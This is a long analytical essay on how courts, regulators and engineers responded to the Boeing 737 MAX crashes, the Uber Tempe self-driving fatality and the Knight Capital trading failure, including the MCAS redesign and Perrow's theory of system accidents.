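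Justice Department prosecutors said in August 2024 that they had not charged Boeing with causing the deaths because they lacked the evidence to prosecute more serious crimes. They said that at a trial they would have offered no evidence about the causes of the crashes (Associated Press, in Newsday's *Justice Department defends Boeing plea deal against criticism by 737 Max crash*). ABC News's copy of the story names those crimes as manslaughter and death resulting from fraud involving aircraft parts. According to the trade publication ch-aviation, the department could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the fraud had directly and proximately caused the crashes.

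This reason is believable, because defence lawyers could have pointed to the repair shop in Florida, the incomplete log and the pilots' use of trim. An act can be a legal cause of a death even when other things contributed to it, so the many failures made the case harder to prove but not impossible. American law on corporate crime probably mattered too. It holds a company criminally responsible for what its employees do, so prosecutors generally look for particular employees who acted with the necessary intent. They had two such people for the deception, but knowledge of the danger in the design was scattered among engineers, test pilots and managers.

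### The technical pilot and the SEC settlements

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the only person American prosecutors took to trial over the aircraft. A jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. His main defence was that Boeing had made him a scapegoat for the failings of its corporate culture.

Prosecutors later cited Forkner's acquittal as evidence that a jury might also acquit Boeing. Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in charge of the company's case, replied that the government's own case against Boeing was about its culture and so was consistent with Forkner's defence. In the 2021 agreement, however, the government had stated that the misconduct was not pervasive at Boeing and that senior management had not facilitated it. Cassell, speaking as an advocate, complained in 2024 that blaming a few midlevel test pilots hid a conspiracy that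 "went all the way to the top" (Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024)), but no court has tested that claim.

In September 2022 the SEC settled a separate case against Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, finding that they had misled investors about the safety of the MAX after the Lion Air crash. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. As in the criminal case, the authorities penalized Boeing for misleading statements rather than for the aircraft's design.

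### What Judge O'Connor said about causation

The courts considered whether the fraud had caused the deaths, but only to decide who counted as a victim. The Crime Victims' Rights Act gives anyone "directly and proximately harmed" by a federal crime the right to confer with prosecutors, and relatives can exercise it on behalf of the dead. The Justice Department had negotiated the 2021 agreement without the families, and in February 2020 it had wrongly told one of their representatives that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department argued that the FAA was the conspiracy's only victim.

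At hearings in August 2022, two experts called by the families supported a causal argument with three steps:

1. If Boeing had been truthful, the FAA would have required simulator training on MCAS.
2. Regulators and airlines abroad would have adopted the same training.
3. With that training, the pilots of both flights would have landed safely.

The department and Boeing cross-examined the experts and argued that such a limited deception could not foreseeably have had these consequences. Neither offered evidence of its own (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Boeing Deferred Prosecution Agreement on the Ropes*). On 21 October 2022, O'Connor accepted all three steps, ruling that the deaths would not have happened without the conspiracy and that the crashes were a foreseeable consequence of it (Insurance Journal, 2022).

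The third step is the weakest. The crew of Ethiopian 302 had written instructions on runaway trim and still lost control. Simulator practice would have prepared them much better, but nobody can be certain that it would have saved both aircraft. O'Connor heard evidence from only one side and did not need proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so his ruling does not contradict the prosecutors' later statement that they could not prove causation in a criminal trial.

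"Foreseeable" in law is also an easier test to meet than "anticipated" in Perrow's theory. O'Connor reasoned that ordinary people could predict that inadequate training might lead to a disaster. They could predict this without imagining a false vane reading, repeated trim commands and alarms that called for three different procedures. The crashes could have met the legal test even if nobody could have anticipated that interaction, so the ruling does not settle whether they were system accidents.

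The ruling gave the families the legal standing that the government had denied them, but it did not undo the agreement. In February 2023 O'Connor held that he had no power to change its terms. That year he also wrote that Boeing's crime might properly be considered the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history" (Newsmax, 2026, quoting Reuters).

### From a guilty plea to no prosecution

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. This meant Boeing could face trial on the original charge, but in July it agreed to plead guilty instead.

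Many families thought this plea deal was too lenient, and on 5 December 2024 O'Connor rejected it. He objected that it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the independent monitor who would oversee Boeing, and that it required the choice to follow the department's diversity policy (OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024)). Family members welcomed the decision, but it ended up helping Boeing. The company was free to contest the charge again, and a new administration took office while the two sides renegotiated (Fortune, 2025). By late May 2025 prosecutors had dropped their demand for a guilty plea.

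The replacement was a non-prosecution agreement with a term of two years. Boeing again admitted the conspiracy, but the government would withdraw the charge. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) has three main sums:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $487.2 million, half of which Boeing had paid under the 2021 agreement |
| Second fund for the families | $444.5 million, or about $1.28 million for each person killed |
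| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes | At least $455 million |

Excluding the half of the penalty that Boeing had already paid, the total is about $1.14 billion. An appeals court later described $1.1 billion as "fines", but the new fine was about a fifth of that. The largest new sum was money for Boeing to spend on itself. Spending from July 2024 onward counted toward it, and some of the money may have gone to work the company would have done anyway.

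Prosecutors calculated the families' fund with help from experts on economic loss. The deaths therefore affected how much Boeing paid, although prosecutors did not charge the company with causing them.

The families disagreed about the deal. According to the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025), relatives or lawyers of more than 110 victims supported the deal, did not oppose it or supported settling before trial. One lawyer reported that the families of 47 victims gave "reluctant approval" and wanted finality, certainty and some restitution. Others wanted a trial. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on Ethiopian 302, said there would be no meaningful accountability without one (Yamat, in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive a*).

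O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he thought the deal was bad. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) gives his reasons. After arguing that Boeing could not reform without an independent monitor, the government was now letting Boeing choose its own consultant. O'Connor also called the supposed risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. But under the federal rule on dismissals, as the appeals courts interpret it, a judge must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith. He can refuse a dismissal if, for example, they have taken a bribe, but not just because he thinks they have misjudged the public interest.

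The government's best answer to his criticism was that the FAA had increased its supervision of Boeing after the door-plug accident of January 2024, with full-time inspectors at each of the company's major factories. That supervision may well do more for safety than a monitor of Boeing's anti-fraud programme would, but it does not explain why prosecutors gave up a conviction for a crime the company had confessed to.

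The federal appeals court in New Orleans, the Fifth Circuit, rejected the families' challenges on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The judges held that the dispute over the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the government's obligations under it. They also found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the 2025 agreement, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself. The judges attributed the crashes simply to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS, whereas Indonesia's investigators had listed nine contributing factors for the first crash alone. This simplification did not affect the result, because the case was about the families' rights.

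Cassell wrote in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had called the families' challenge premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. This simplifies the ruling, but he has a point. The court told the families in December 2023 that it was too early to intervene, and the breach finding that made their challenge moot came five months later. The court refused to rehear the case on 22 May 2026, and its decision took formal effect on 18 June, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

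### Civil verdicts against Boeing

Most families settled their lawsuits. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and in return the families gave up any claim to punitive damages. Juries in the remaining cases therefore decide only how much compensation a family is owed for its losses. In November 2025, in the first of these trials to reach a verdict, a federal jury in Chicago awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a consultant for the United Nations. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the same flight (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

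These awards are large partly because juries can include grief and the loss of a relative's companionship, which have no obvious dollar figure in an economic estimate. The awards do not measure how blameworthy Boeing was.

### Uber and its operator

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the Tempe crash, and with Herzberg's parents and son some months later. The daughter said the first settlement was in the low millions. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test its cars in the state. The criminal case took much longer, and only Rafaela Vasquez was convicted.

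Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes how the police changed their view. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said the collision would have been hard to avoid in any mode of driving and that Uber was probably not at fault. Three days after the crash, Uber representatives told police and federal investigators that the software had detected Herzberg but done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. In May, the streaming company Hulu reported that a show had been playing on Vasquez's phone. The police then calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg, and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

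A manager at Uber phoned the lead detective because he was worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame. He said the company had ignored risks in its hurry to put cars on the road, and he called it "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". The call seems to have had little effect. In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case, Sheila Polk of Yavapai County, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but she did not explain how she had reached that conclusion.

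In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

One possible explanation for the difference is that Vasquez was easier to prosecute. She had a single clear duty, to watch the road, and a video showed her neglecting it. Uber's decisions to remove the second operator, switch off Volvo's braking system and leave recordings unwatched involved many people, and no law required Uber to decide otherwise. Even if this explanation is right, she was not necessarily more to blame. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not put safety first.

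When Herzberg's daughter sued Arizona for negligence, the state's lawyers argued that Uber was "vicariously liable" for its employee. An employer can be vicariously liable without having done anything wrong itself, so even this argument against Uber was based on the operator's error rather than Uber's organizational errors. The case was dismissed.

### Knight and the market access rule

Knight broke the market access rule, which requires trading controls to be reasonably designed. The SEC had to show that Knight's controls fell short of this standard, but not that anyone meant to break the rule or that the missing controls had caused the loss. The order of October 2013, in the SEC's first case under the rule, named the company but no individual. Knight had to pay the $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

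A rule of this kind suits an organizational error better than a fraud charge does. Knight's mistakes were spread over several people and many years, so a prosecutor would have found no individual with a guilty mind. The company still lacked a control that the rule required.

The word "reasonably" also leaves some room for Perrow's theory, because a firm would not necessarily have broken the rule if its loss came from an interaction that no reasonable control could have stopped. Knight could not make this argument, because an automatic limit would have stopped its orders.

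### Whether the type of accident affected the outcome

O'Connor's dismissal order and the Fifth Circuit's opinion do not mention Perrow or his categories. Narrower judgements about who or what had caused the harm did influence the cases. Some of that influence is recorded in official documents, and some is only plausible.

| Outcome | Judgement about the cause | Evidence for the connection |
|---|---|---|
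| Families gained the rights of crime victims | Boeing's fraud foreseeably caused the crashes | O'Connor gave this as his reason |
| Boeing faced a fraud charge and not a manslaughter charge | Prosecutors could not prove that the fraud caused the deaths | The department gave this as its reason |
| Knight paid a penalty | The firm lacked adequate controls | This was the violation |
| The jury acquitted Forkner | He was a scapegoat for Boeing's culture | Inferred, since the verdict came without reasons |
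| Prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber | The operator's inattention caused the crash | Inferred, although the police called the crash avoidable |

In Tempe, the NTSB's finding of probable cause did not start the case against Vasquez, although her indictment came nine months after the agency's report. The police had blamed her distraction more than a year before the NTSB did, and prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. The agency's wording may have made the case seem stronger to the public.

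### Deterrence or learning

The argument for penalties is simplest when an accident was preventable. If a company can save money by omitting a check, and other people bear most of the harm, a penalty gives it a reason to pay for the check. This argument applies to Boeing and Uber, which put passengers and pedestrians at risk. It applies less well to Knight, which bore most of its own loss. Suppose a similar firm has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $460 million. Its expected loss is $4.6 million a year. The prospect of a $12 million penalty adds only $120,000 to that, which is unlikely to sway a firm that already ignores the larger amount.

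Penalties for missing controls would deter more if regulators imposed them before anything went wrong. Clearfield and colleagues doubt this can work in trading, because examiners cannot understand each firm's software in detail and mostly find minor errors that the firms have reported themselves. That objection holds for a fault like the broken counter in Power Peg, but an examiner can ask whether a limit stops orders automatically, and watch a test of it, without reading any code.

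They argue more broadly that enforcement was designed for dishonest people and does little about errors that arise from complexity. They write that firms treat an order like the one against Knight as a punishment, and so cooperate as little as possible and focus on the order's details instead of reconsidering the safety of their systems. They prefer aviation's approach, in which mechanics, pilots and controllers can report their own violations and avoid sanctions if the violations were unintentional. They also want regulators to rely more on firms to monitor themselves, as the FAA began to do with airlines after the ValuJet crash of 1996.

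Uber's treatment of its operators suggests that punishment discourages reporting. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Managers checked the video, found that he had kept typing while the car was moving, and dismissed him to set an example. Anyone who heard about this had a good reason not to report a similar lapse. The threat of dismissal also did not reliably keep operators off their phones. Another operator dismissed for taking a photograph had designed the poster warning his colleagues not to use their phones. Both men told Wired that they would not have done it with a second person in the car. They had an interest in saying so, but their claim is consistent with what Uber lost when it removed the second operator.

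A criminal investigation can also make witnesses less open. When Vasquez told the NTSB in April 2018 that her phone had been in her purse, her own lawyer and Uber's were present, and the police were investigating her for manslaughter. The threat of prison gave her a reason to be guarded, though nobody can tell whether she would have described that evening differently without it.

Boeing's case weakens the argument for replacing punishment with cooperation. The FAA was already relying on the company to monitor much of its own work, and Boeing employees deceived the agency. A regulator cannot learn from a company that misleads it, so punishing deception protects the exchange of information that learning requires. Aviation's reporting system similarly protects people who disclose honest mistakes but not those who deliberately broke a rule.

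The penalties may not have worked well on Boeing, which avoided the strongest sanction, a conviction. It broke the 2021 agreement despite the threat of prosecution, and in September 2025 the FAA proposed fining it $3.1 million for safety violations that included interfering with the independence of safety officials. But prosecutors credited Boeing with considerable improvements to its compliance programme, and nobody knows how the company would have behaved without any penalty.

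Clearfield and his co-authors want independent investigations of market failures, and these can be held without giving up penalties. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB and the police investigated at the same time, and the NTSB made its recommendations before the grand jury indicted Vasquez.

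## Redesigns and new rules

Engineers who change a design after an accident have to decide what was wrong with it, whereas a court can close a case without deciding how the accident happened. If the problem was a weak sensor, engineers can improve it. If one part had a harmful effect on another, they have to change the connection between them. If a company kept overlooking evidence, repairing the aircraft doesn't solve that problem. After the MAX crashes, Boeing and its regulators acted on all three diagnoses, but much faster on some than on others.

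### The revised MCAS

In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX return to service after a review that took more than 60,000 hours of its staff's time. In its summary, the FAA (2020) lists seven safety issues and a correction for each. The revised MCAS works in four steps:

1. Each flight control computer receives the readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time once the flaps are up, the computer turns off MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system until the end of the flight, and a warning light shows that it has done so.
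2. If the readings are close enough, the computer takes the middle value of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. With readings of 4 and 9 and a previous result of 5, it uses 5. This limits the effect of a vane that swings back and forth.
3. MCAS acts only when the angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it, and it can then move the stabilizer by no more than 2.5 degrees in total. If a pilot trims, MCAS pauses and can later use only what remains of that allowance. It cannot start again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold.
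4. The computer compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a limit, MCAS turns off for the rest of the flight. The limit leaves pilots able to hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

The vanes differed by about 20 degrees on Lion Air 610 and by almost 60 on Ethiopian 302, so the new comparison alone would probably have kept MCAS from acting on either flight. The other protections matter if the comparison misses a fault, such as when both vanes read too high by a similar amount. MCAS can still depend on one vane, because if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor, the computers continue with the other. A false reading from the remaining sensor could then trigger MCAS once. The FAA considers two independent sensor failures on the same flight extremely improbable.

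MCAS can safely turn itself off because the aircraft can fly without it. In flight tests, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency found that the MAX remained stable without MCAS, although it needed the function to comply fully with the rules on handling (*Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report*, 2021). Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out that Boeing had to change little of MCAS to make a false activation harmless. This is further evidence that the original hazard came from poor design and not from unavoidable complexity.

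| Change | Diagnosis | Link it breaks in the accident sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both vanes | Harmful interaction | A false reading moves the stabilizer |
| One activation per event | Harmful interaction | The pilot's trim input resets MCAS |
| Limit on total movement | Harmful interaction | Repeated commands overpower the control column |
| Activate the AOA DISAGREE alert on every MAX | Weak part (display software) | Crews and mechanics do not learn that the vanes differ |
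| Add an independent check after sensor repairs | Weak part (sensor) | A repair shop's mistake reaches an aircraft |
| New checklists and training | Faulty organization, which had relied on untested assumptions about pilots | Several alarms delay the right response |

The review also found possible causes of a runaway stabilizer that had played no part in the crashes. One was a very unlikely fault inside a flight control computer, which would have required pilots to respond quickly. Boeing made each computer check the other's trim commands and block them if the two disagree for a total of one second. Another was damage to a bundle of wires that ran too close together, so Boeing separated them. EASA notes that the rules in force when Boeing first certified the MAX should have eliminated this risk.

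### Alarms, checklists and training

A faulty angle-of-attack (AOA) vane on the 737 MAX should no longer cause a dive, but it can still set off the stick shaker and other alarms. The AOA DISAGREE alert now appears when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

Boeing also revised or added eight checklists. The runaway stabilizer checklist now covers movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement, so it applies to the bursts that MCAS produced. It also includes a step that pilots must memorize, controlling airspeed with the thrust levers, and a note that slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn. Both would have been useful to the crew of Ethiopian 302, who left the engines at takeoff thrust. American airline pilots had to complete special training, including training on MCAS, before flying the MAX again.

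The original MCAS design relied on crews responding quickly to a failure. The FAA said it aimed to ensure that safe flight would no longer depend on how quickly a crew carries out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

EASA went further. In its simulator tests, the old procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much to do, so the revised version lets them silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. EASA also barred the MAX from operations that require especially precise navigation, because tests had not shown that the aircraft was accurate enough after a sensor failure. It raised the minimum height for using the autopilot to allow pilots a full second to recognize a problem, instead of the half second Boeing had assumed.

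EASA's review also pointed to organizational problems at Boeing. When the agency's pilots simulated various failures, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. The agency then examined hazard assessments for six systems and found enough shortcomings to question whether Boeing was following accepted practice. It found no immediate danger in those systems, but concluded that the weaknesses in the development of MCAS "were not an isolated case".

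Boeing agreed to develop a further protection against false angle-of-attack readings and introduced it on the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, according to *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). Existing MAX aircraft must have the protection, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, by October 2029 (*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, AVweb). Boeing and the FAA dealt with the dive less than two years after the second crash, but some aircraft may fly without the full remedy for the confusing alarms until more than ten years after it.

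### A simulation of the old and new logic

David, Momoh and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Swiss Cheese and STAMP Model*, try to measure the improvement. They let each version of MCAS move the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and they record its position every half second for ten seconds. They then calculate the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the starting position. The result is 1.68 degrees for the old version and 0.79 for the new one, a reduction of 53 percent.

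The reduction depends on the assumption that the new MCAS stops after 0.9 degrees. In the FAA's summary, the limit is 2.5 degrees, the same as before. With that limit, the two versions would behave identically in this test, so there would be no reduction. The figures for the old version also mistakenly skip a step at four seconds and let the stabilizer pass its 2.5-degree limit. Correcting both mistakes gives an error of about 1.56 degrees instead of 1.68.

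The simulation omits the most important changes. It includes neither a pilot, whose trim inputs could reset the old MCAS, nor a second vane, whose reading could turn off the new one. It also counts all stabilizer movement as error, although MCAS is supposed to move the stabilizer when the angle of attack really is high. David and colleagues recommend that later simulations include pilot inputs. Their figures show the effect of a lower limit, but they are not evidence that the redesign made the aircraft safer.

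### Certification reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, treating the crashes as partly the result of faulty organizations. The law required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing says the law also requires fuller documentation of safety assessments and human factors evaluations. Better documents would have made MCAS easier for the FAA to understand, but only testing would have shown how pilots would respond to it.

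The law also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after the end of 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them in return for the new protections against false readings and alarms. Safety was an argument for the exemption, because pilots who move between versions of the MAX benefit from having the same cockpit. The exemption also spared Boeing a costly redesign and left the MAX with an alerting system that EASA had found weak.

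The NTSB (2019) had made seven recommendations to the FAA, all about how pilots interact with alarms and automatic systems. It wanted manufacturers of all airliners to consider every alert a failure could produce, and the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots. Airlinerwatch (2023) reports that a 2023 review by the US transportation department found that the FAA still lacked quantifiable data on human factors and had not changed its guidance on assessing risk after an accident in more than a decade. The FAA had relied on that kind of assessment when it let the MAX keep flying between the two crashes.

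In August 2024 the FAA issued a broader rule on system safety assessments. It applies more consistent criteria across an aircraft's systems, with a focus on latent failures, which stay hidden until something else fails. For example, a backup may have been broken for months before the main system fails and someone notices. Where designers cannot avoid a latent failure that would leave the aircraft one more failure away from a catastrophe, the rule limits the probability that the latent failure is present to one in 1,000.

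This rule comes closest to addressing Perrow's concern, because it requires manufacturers to look for dangerous combinations of failures. But it covers only combinations they can identify, and it deals mainly with equipment. Boeing's assessment of MCAS misjudged how pilots would respond, so the NTSB's recommendations address the cause of the MAX crashes more directly.

### Uber's changes and the rules on automated driving

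Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the Tempe crash. The NTSB describes changes that correspond to all three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Uber's change |
|---|---|
| Weak part | The software keeps an object's history when its classification changes, and can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk |
| Harmful interaction | Volvo's emergency braking stays on, with new radar frequencies and rules for which system has priority |
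| Faulty organization | Two people ride in each car, a camera alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away, and a separate department handles safety |

Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the brakes build up force four times as fast. If the car in Tempe had begun braking under these rules 1.2 seconds before impact and reached the 0.92 g that the police measured on that road, it would have slowed by about 20 mph and hit Elaine Herzberg at roughly 23 mph. With only the delay removed, it would have hit her at 35 mph.

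After the crash, Uber at first limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. A car can stop from that speed in about a third of the distance it needs at 44 mph. Tempe replaced the brick paving on the median, which looked like a path, with rocks.

Uber also began setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish this work, which the company expected to take four to five years. But in December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, so there are no results from the complete system at Uber.

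The NTSB's other recommendations concerned oversight. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, to require a safety assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads and to evaluate whether the safeguards were adequate. It asked Arizona to require an application and have experts review it before granting a permit, and it wanted other states to hear about the crash and do the same.

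Federal oversight has since relied more on crash reports than on prior approval. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and in 2025 it relaxed some of those requirements. At the start of 2026, developers still did not have to submit a safety assessment to the federal government before testing. State rules vary, and California requires permits. Crash reports can show a pattern across many companies, but they would not have shown before Herzberg's death that Uber was not watching its recordings of operators.

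### Trading systems after Knight

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which covers exchanges, clearing agencies, the services that distribute market data and the larger private trading venues. These organizations must test their systems, plan for failures, review their controls every year and report serious problems to the SEC. The rule addresses organizational causes of failure by regulating how they manage their technology. It also addresses interaction, because a failure at one of them can disrupt many firms.

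Regulation SCI would not have covered SMARS, because Knight was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades for itself and its customers, and the rule does not apply to a broker-dealer's order router. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest broker-dealers, including those responsible for at least 10 percent of trading by value. Knight's share of American stock trading had been about that large, so it might have qualified. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

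Regulation SCI's testing requirements might have led Knight to find the server with the old code. But the market access rule already required an automatic limit, which was a more useful protection, so Knight's loss is a better argument for enforcing that rule than for extending Regulation SCI.

Exchanges also introduced price limits for individual stocks in 2013. Trading in a stock now pauses for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly. These pauses might have interrupted Knight's orders in the stocks whose prices moved most, but they would not have stopped the router from sending orders in the others.

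### Simpler systems or more parts

Perrow warned that safety devices can add complexity, and the redesigned MAX is a small example. During test flights of the new software, a warning light for the stabilizer trim came on although nothing was wrong. The two flight control computers were using slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

| Remedy | Complexity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
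| Comparing vanes and cross-checking computers | Adds parts, but blocks a dangerous connection | Little change |
| One MCAS activation per event | Removes the loop between MCAS and the pilot's trim | Looser, since pilots no longer face a new command every few seconds |
| Separating the MAX's wires | Lower | Little change |
| Volvo's braking alongside Uber's | Adds a part and rules of priority | Looser, because the car can brake without waiting for the operator |
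| Second operator in the test car | Adds a component that must communicate with the first | Looser, because someone else can notice a hazard |
| Lower test speed | Little change | Looser |
| Pauses in stock trading | Adds a rule that other programs must handle | Looser |

Most of the remedies added something to the system, but that matters less than whether the addition can cause harm when it is wrong. Comparing the vanes' readings adds a few calculations and prevents a failure that killed 346 people. If the comparison turns off MCAS unnecessarily, the crew loses a function that the aircraft can do without. If a car brakes hard unnecessarily on a fast road, the car behind may hit it, so Uber's engineers had more reason to worry about false alarms.

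### The MAX since its return

No known MAX accident since the return to service has involved MCAS. David and colleagues report two accidents in about 400,000 flight hours before the redesign and none in more than three million hours since. They cite no source for the three million hours, and the current total is probably higher. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026, and if each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly three million hours in about five months.

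Even the lower figure is encouraging, because the old rate would have led to 15 accidents in three million hours. By the rule used for software tests, three million hours without an accident supports a rate below about one per million hours. That bound is still far above the regulators' one in a billion. A count of flights on which a vane failed and MCAS stayed off would be better evidence, because most flights don't test the redesign.

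The MAX has had an accident since its redesign. On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after takeoff, though nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets nearby, and that the plane left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Nobody had recorded that the plug was opened, so no one knew to inspect it afterwards. In June 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also criticized the FAA's supervision.

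By Perrow's definitions this was a component failure accident. It had no technical connection to MCAS, and the redesigned system's comparison of two vanes could not have detected missing bolts. Different people designed MCAS and closed the plug, so one bad culture does not necessarily explain both. But in each case the FAA had relied on Boeing's own checks, which failed to catch a dangerous mistake. Correcting MCAS removed one hazard but provided no evidence about how well the company controlled the others.

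After the blowout, the FAA increased its inspections and limited Boeing's production, but it has since relaxed some of its restrictions. According to *Chính thức cấp giấy 'khai sinh' máy bay Boeing 737 MAX 7*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the agency raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 42 in October 2025 and 47 in March 2026. In July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing the airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after finding that production quality was consistent. The FAA (2026) says its inspectors will stay in the factories and assess Boeing's safety management system and safety culture.

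## Whether an inevitable accident can also be preventable

Boeing later made a false MCAS activation harmless with fairly small changes, so the two MAX crashes were hardly inevitable. Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to have accidents. Both claims can be true, because his argument is about a class of systems over a long period of use and doesn't imply that any particular accident had to happen.

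### The inevitability argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A complex system has more possible interactions among its parts than anyone can examine.
2. Some of the unexamined interactions are harmful.
3. Tight coupling leaves operators too little time to recover once a harmful interaction begins.
4. Every period of use therefore carries some chance of an accident, and with enough use an accident will occur.

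The first step is easy to accept because engineers can't examine every combination of parts in a large system. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. An engineer who examined one combination a minute, nonstop, would finish the pairs in just under a year and the groups of three in 316 years. In practice, engineers dismiss most combinations at once because the parts seem unrelated, but they can miss real interactions this way, such as one between an airliner's coffee maker and its warning lights.

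The last step depends on what happens to the chance of an accident over time. If p is the chance of an accident on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of at least one accident in N flights is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The term (1 − p)^N is the probability that all N flights are safe. If p stays at one in a million, the chance of at least one accident is 10 percent after about 105,000 flights, 63 percent after a million and 99 percent after 4.6 million.

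But p need not stay the same. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of an accident in its first year, and its engineers halve the chance every year after that. The chances add up to less than 2 percent, however long the system runs. An accident is inevitable only if something keeps p from falling like this. Perrow thinks something does, because safety devices add interactions of their own. Dulac and colleagues give an example from 1966, when a piece of zirconium that designers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Safety devices can therefore cause accidents, but we can learn only from accident records whether this risk usually outweighs their benefit.

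The formula also applies to any kind of accident, including the most ordinary. Drunk driving will kill people in a large country every year, and each of those deaths is preventable.

The probability p is an average across flights, and the risk of an individual flight can be higher or lower. The Lion Air aircraft took off on its last flight with a miscalibrated sensor, so its risk was far above average. If mechanics had replaced the sensor overnight, the flight would have been about as safe as any other MAX flight, but the fleet would have remained just as dangerous. The FAA's estimate of about 15 further crashes also applied to the fleet, not to any particular flight.

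### The MAX compared with other airliners

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2021) gives the MAX's rate through 2020 as 7.12 fatal hull losses per million departures. (A hull loss destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond repair.) Two crashes at that rate imply about 281,000 flights, nearly all of them before the grounding in March 2019. The table compares the MAX's rate with that of the previous generation of 737, from the same document, and with an average for large jets published by the Flight Safety Foundation.

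| Aircraft | Fatal accidents per million departures | Chance of at least one in 281,000 flights | Flights needed for an even chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous 737 generation | 0.09 | 2.5% | 7.7 million |
| All large jets, 2005–2014 | 0.32 | 8.6% | 2.2 million |
| 737 MAX, to the end of 2020 | 7.12 | 86% | 97,000 |

The MAX's accident rate was about 22 times the average and 79 times that of the aircraft it replaced. The average includes fatal accidents in which the aircraft survived, so the real gap between it and the MAX's rate is slightly larger. All three figures come from the data of Boeing, which had no reason to exaggerate the danger of its own aircraft.

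Two crashes are a small sample, so the 95 percent range for the underlying rate is wide, from about 0.9 to 26 per million flights. Even the bottom of that range is well above the average. An aircraft of average safety would have had about a 1 in 260 chance of two or more fatal accidents in so few flights. There are dozens of airliner models, so one of them might have had such a start by bad luck. But the MAX's two crashes shared a cause, which makes luck a poor explanation.

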